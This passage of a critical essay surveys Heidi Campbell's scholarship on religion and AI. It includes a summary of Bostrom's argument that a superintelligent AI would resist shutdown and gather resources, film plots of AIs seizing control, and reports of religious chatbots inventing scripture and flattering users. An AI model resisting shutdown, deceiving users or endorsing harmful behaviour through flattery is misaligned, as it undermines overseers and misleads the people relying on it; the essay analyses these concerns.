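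Campbell has also guest-edited journal issues. She and Mia Lövheim edited one on religion online and offline in 2011 and another on methods and theory for New Media and Society in 2017. In 2020 she edited an issue of Ecclesial Practices on digital ecclesiology, and she and Kristian Petersen edited one on public scholarship for the Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture. Her CV lists with her guest-edited issues a 1999 collection on film, television and the internet, which she edited with Jolyon Mitchell, one of her doctoral supervisors.

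Series editors and managing editors have more influence than board members, because a series editor helps decide which book proposals go forward and a managing editor helps run a journal from week to week, while board members usually just advise and review articles. Campbell was most influential around 2018 to 2021, when she was both a series editor at Routledge and managing editor of the *Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture*. She was also vice president of the International Society for Media, Religion and Culture, and then its president from 2021 to 2023. The society produces the journal with Brill, and members of the society's board sit on the editorial board, according to the journal. During the same years, universities in the United States, Israel, Italy and South Africa asked her to assess scholars for appointment or promotion.

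The Network gave Campbell another way to draw attention to people's work. Her 2021 yearbook listed ten notable articles, introduced scholars to watch and honoured two student theses. The Network's advisory board, made up of key contributors to her *Digital Religion* textbook, helped recommend the articles. The Portobello Bookshop notes that the Network's first Digital Religion Research Award went to Ruth Tsuria, Campbell's former student and co-editor. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean that the Network's honours are not independent of Campbell's circle. She did look beyond her university, though, as the two student theses came from SOAS in London and Syracuse University in New York.

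## How AI entered her work, and what she says about it

Campbell came to AI through a debate about whether people should use technology to change human nature. In 2003 she began attending a summer seminar on Christianity and the sciences at Oxford. That year a group from the seminar invited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then president of the World Transhumanist Association, to explain his movement's ideals. Transhumanists think people should be free to remake themselves with technology. Many also discuss a "posthuman" future, in which merging with technology gives people new abilities or even a new identity.

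Some later meetings were tense. At a conference in Toronto in 2004, several transhumanists asked during the open discussion how they might manipulate believers out of their ignorance. Campbell still thought the conversation worth having, and she guest-edited a journal issue on it with the philosopher Mark Walker. They introduced the issue together in *Religion and Transhumanism* (Campbell and Walker, 2005), and each wrote a section of their own.

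In hers, Campbell argues that believers and transhumanists both long for a transformed world but disagree about whether God or posthumans will direct the change, and about what people are worth. She cites Bostrom's view that it makes no moral difference whether a conscious being runs on silicon or on neurons. She replies that Jews, Christians and Muslims believe people bear their creator's image, which gives them value apart from anything they might become. She was already considering artificial minds, and expected a "posthuman other", whether a cyborg or some other sentient being, to test how far both groups accept those unlike themselves.

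She published two more articles on the subject in 2006. Campbell lists them on her CV as *Postcyborg Ethics*, in a media ecology journal, and *On Posthumans, Transhumanism and Cyborgs*, which proposes a conversation between transhumanists and Christians. She returned to posthuman ideas in a 2016 article on religious digital creatives and a 2021 article on online church during the pandemic.

### AI in films

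Campbell (2016), in *Problematizing the Human-Technology Relationship through Techno-Spiritual Myths*, examined three science fiction films about AI. She matched each with a "techno-spiritual myth", a story that gives technology a religious role:

- In *The Machine*, scientists build a conscious android from a murdered colleague's brain scans, and it rebels against the official who wants an obedient soldier. Campbell connects the film with David Noble's account of technology as a way for people to gain godlike powers.
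- In *Transcendence*, a dying researcher's wife and a colleague upload his mind to a computer. It heals the sick and then takes control of them. Here the myth is Erik Davis's "techgnosis", in which technology itself becomes a god.
- In *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha, which outgrows him and leaves. Campbell uses William Stahl's idea that devotion to technology can work like a religion.

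The third film matters most for her later work. Samantha begins as a helpmate, but Campbell calls the partnership "an unequal relationship", because the machine can keep developing after the man reaches his limits. Campbell chose one film for each myth, so the article explains the myths well but cannot show how common they are in films about AI.

Her answers about real AI were still close to this material in about 2020, when Boetcher interviewed her for the organisation AI and Faith. Asked whether AI was part of the work of religious digital creatives, she described the creatives as augmented humans, or cyborgs, because they use technology to reach beyond their bodies, and did not mention any AI system. She also advised religious people in the technology industry to start from a value their secular colleagues share, such as the Golden Rule, and to accept that they might have to express their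 principles in different language.

### *Thinking Tools* and the warnings about extinction

Campbell turned to current AI systems in 2023. In early May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned that AI posed an existential risk to humanity. Over the next three months Campbell followed the coverage with Pauline Hope Cheong, her co-editor on the Oxford handbook. In *Thinking Tools on AI, Religion & Culture*, Campbell and Cheong (2023) accuse the media of "fear mongering" and compare many reports to recycled plots from science fiction films.

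They also objected that most of the commentators they noticed were white men with a Western outlook, and that the more hopeful ones were often hostile to religion. So they invited only women scholars to contribute, and asked each for 500 to 1,000 words that would offer questions or principles and not just criticism. Eleven authors, from doctoral students to senior professors, wrote the ten essays, which cover Buddhism, Christianity, Islam and Judaism. In one, Fadwa AbdelRahman and Reeham Mohammed describe the robots that guide pilgrims in Mecca in 11 languages, and the Muslims who object when robots look human.

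Campbell and Cheong give no count of articles or speakers, so their complaint about representation is a plausible impression. Campbell's chapter relies on a Guardian interview from that May with Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, so major newspapers were giving space to at least some of the people she and Cheong wanted to hear.

The best-known warning of those months was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Beth Singler, who studies AI and religion at the University of Zurich, quotes it in her chapter: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The sentence contains no argument, but Bostrom had published a detailed one in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have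 almost any goal, and that people might be unable to stop it. He thought it would probably resist being switched off and gather resources, because both help with most goals.

Campbell and Cheong do not answer this argument. They criticise who was speaking and in what tone, and a reader could agree with them and still believe that the danger is real. Singler comes closer to an answer. She reports that many AI ethicists think talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. That is a reason to doubt that extinction should be the priority, but it does not show that the risk is small. Her comparison with religious prophecies of the end of the world does not show this either, since a prediction can resemble a religious story and still be correct.

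The editors also confuse the worry that AI is sentient with the worry that it could cause harm. They write that Hinton's message appeared similar to that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had announced that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require sentience, because a machine could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything. In the same introduction, the editors complain about "instant AI experts" and wrongly say that Hinton created the first neural network in 2012. Researchers had been building neural networks since the 1950s.

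### AI as a "nonhuman other"

Campbell's chapter is more ambitious than the introduction. She begins with Martin Buber, a Jewish philosopher whose work she discovered during her summers at Oxford. Buber distinguished an "I-Thou" relationship, in which people meet as equals, from an "I-It" relationship, in which a person treats someone or something as an object. Writers on the theology of technology usually put people on the "Thou" side and machines on the "It" side. Campbell thinks this encourages people to discuss AI as if it had nothing to do with the companies and culture that produced it.

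She traces that culture to Henry Ford's factories. In her account, the technology industry learned to value efficiency, individualism and constant progress from their standard products, closely divided labour and specialised equipment. She uses Chowdhury's term "moral outsourcing" for passing moral decisions to people outside the technology business. She concludes that governments should hold companies to account for what they build and sell, and that religious people should form I-Thou relationships with technologists.

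Campbell also proposes a new category for AI, between "It" and "Thou". She suggests calling it "intermediary" or "nonhuman other", and rejects "cyborg" and "avatar" as too ideologically loaded. She concedes that the idea raises contentious questions about personhood and sentience.

The two proposals conflict. Campbell objects to "othering" technology in a way that separates it from its makers, but then recommends calling it an "other". Someone who reads in a newspaper that a nonhuman other gave a person bad advice is less likely to ask which company trained it. Her argument for corporate responsibility is clearer without the new category.

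### The forum on religion and agency

In February 2025 Campbell opened the Social Science Research Council's *Religion, Agency and AI Forum*, a set of essays by scholars of media and religion. In her introduction, *Considering the Role of Religion and Agency in an Age of AI* (2025), she asks how people now negotiate between the human spirit, agency and religion. She defines agency as the capacity to act independently and make choices, and thinks AI can both strengthen and weaken it. For example, an app that tailors prayers to someone's calendar gives them more control over their spiritual routine, but its algorithm may steer them without their noticing. She finds it unhelpful to call AI "either a savior or a slave maker".

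Her closing essay, *Navigating Human Agency, Uniqueness, and the Integration of Spiritual Practices*, applies RSST to AI. She designed the method to help researchers explain how a community reached a decision about technology, but she now recommends that communities use it themselves. A congregation would go through the four steps, starting with how it had dealt with earlier media.

The steps are sensible, and people can start on them without technical training. But Campbell offers no example of a community that has used RSST to assess AI, and a method that describes decisions well may not improve them. The assessment may also come too late. Rota and Krüger had already objected that members often adopt a technology before their leaders take a position, and anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot about God.

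Campbell wants religious leaders to work with designers so that spiritual technologies fit a community's values, and she wants companies to consult the religious groups they hope to sell to. Cheong gave the forum examples of such influence. The Episcopalian chatbot Cathy prioritises official church resources. Xian'er, a robot monk, answers hard questions with replies such as "Wait, I will ask my Master", which reinforces the authority of the temple's lead priest. Religious organisations can evidently shape their own chatbots and robots, but they have much less influence over the large language models that technology companies train for the general public. Campbell doesn't explain what would persuade those companies to consult religious groups.

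At the end of the essay, she suggests seeing AI as a companion, in a relationship of "understanding, support, and reciprocity" where each side is responsible for the other. She argues that this might persuade religious communities to engage with AI, because "one cannot have input into a relationship that does not exist". She also thinks two other comparisons may be fruitful for religious reflection. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has described AI as a "new digital species", and Randall Reed, another contributor, compared it to a saint who guides and helps devotees.

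### The study of 45 religious GPTs

Campbell's most practical work on AI came out of a graduate seminar she taught in 2025. She and her students examined 45 religious GPTs, which are language-model chatbots for religious study, prayer, guidance or sermon preparation. She presents the results as advice for pastors in *Religious AI*, an article for Faith & Leadership.

The GPTs served Christians, Muslims and Buddhists, among others. Some led users through loving-kindness meditation or contemplative prayer, and others helped with word studies of the Hebrew Bible or comparisons of hadiths, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad. The class found that the GPTs advertised similar benefits: religious content at any hour, help in keeping up regular practice, and easy access to instruction. Campbell then gives leaders seven principles:

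1. Treat GPTs as tools, not authorities. They cannot replace scripture, divine guidance or pastoral care, and people who depend on them too heavily risk idolatry.
2. Fact-check a GPT before recommending it. Leaders should look for distorted doctrine, invented quotations and missing ideas.
3. Establish doctrinal guardrails. Leaders should choose a GPT designed for their tradition, or customise one with its creeds and approved texts.
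4. Encourage users to verify references, because GPTs can invent verses or attribute them to the wrong source.
5. Watch for too much affirmation. GPTs tend to be agreeable, and may endorse harmful behaviour or a self-serving interpretation.
6. Protect personal data, and avoid apps that are vague about what they do with it.
7. Find out who made the GPT, and prefer people or institutions that understand both theology and AI ethics.

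Campbell doesn't explain how the class chose the 45 GPTs, what questions the students asked them, or whether anyone scored the answers, and she doesn't refer readers to a fuller report. She doesn't name any GPT that invented a verse or say how often this happened. The principles are therefore informed advice from someone who has looked at many of these products, rather than measurements of how well the products work.

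#### Evidence from other studies

Other researchers have measured something related. According to Premier Christian News' *Study finds AI shows bias in religious responses*, a consortium from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities put hundreds of ethical questions to 14 language models. It also asked more than 1,100 Americans when they expected religion to come up in an answer. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports large gaps:

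| Subject of the question | People considered religion relevant | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The consortium tested general models, so its results don't show how often a religious GPT misquotes scripture. They do support Campbell's third principle, since a pastor who wants a grieving parishioner to hear about faith cannot rely on an ordinary chatbot to raise it. But a chatbot often has no information about whether the person asking is religious, and some mourners would resent an answer that assumed they were, so the omission is not necessarily a fault in the models.

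The researchers also found negative bias towards Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Campbell's seven principles do not cover this problem. She tells leaders to check how a GPT represents their own tradition, so a church could follow all seven and still recommend a chatbot that is unfair to other traditions. The omission is surprising because in *Networked Theology* she asked Christians to think about who counts as a neighbour in digital culture. In her introduction to the forum, she had also announced an essay by Nabil Echchaibi on AI and discrimination against Muslims, but her closing essay does not discuss it.

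A survey by the polling firm Barna gives some support to her warning about misplaced authority. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that 54% of Christians in the survey said they would trust AI's advice on having a sense of meaning or purpose. Saying they would trust the advice is different from acting on it, but the figure suggests that many churchgoers would not share Campbell's caution. Some makers of religious chatbots are cautious too. Cross And Faith tells users that its chatbot should complement pastoral care and that they should check its answers against scripture.

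### A tool or a companion?

Campbell's first principle is hard to reconcile with the metaphor at the end of her forum essay. People owe a tool nothing and can put it away when it stops being useful, whereas companions have claims on each other. A saint fits even less well, because devotees go to saints for the same kind of spiritual guidance that Campbell tells pastors not to seek from a GPT. The conflict is present within the forum essay, where she also writes that AI should serve "as a tool rather than a replacement for human decision-making".

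The advice to pastors is the better guide. A chatbot cannot take responsibility for a user in the way her metaphor requires, and the company that runs it can change or withdraw it at any time. Her fifth principle gives another reason for distance, because a companion that nearly always agrees is a poor adviser on sin or forgiveness. Reed uses the film *Her* to show that people can form a bond with AI like the bond between saints and their devotees, but when Campbell wrote about the film in 2016, she stressed that the relationship was unequal and that the machine left.

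The word "tool" has a weakness too, since it can make a chatbot sound neutral. Campbell addresses this at the end of her article for pastors by warning against treating GPTs as neutral assistants when they favor agreeable answers over true ones.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the companion metaphor is only meant to persuade wary communities to take part in decisions about AI. But treating a chatbot as a companion gives a congregation no say in how it works. For that, the congregation would have to deal with the people who design and sell the chatbot, as Campbell recommended in 2023 when she called for I-Thou relationships with technologists.
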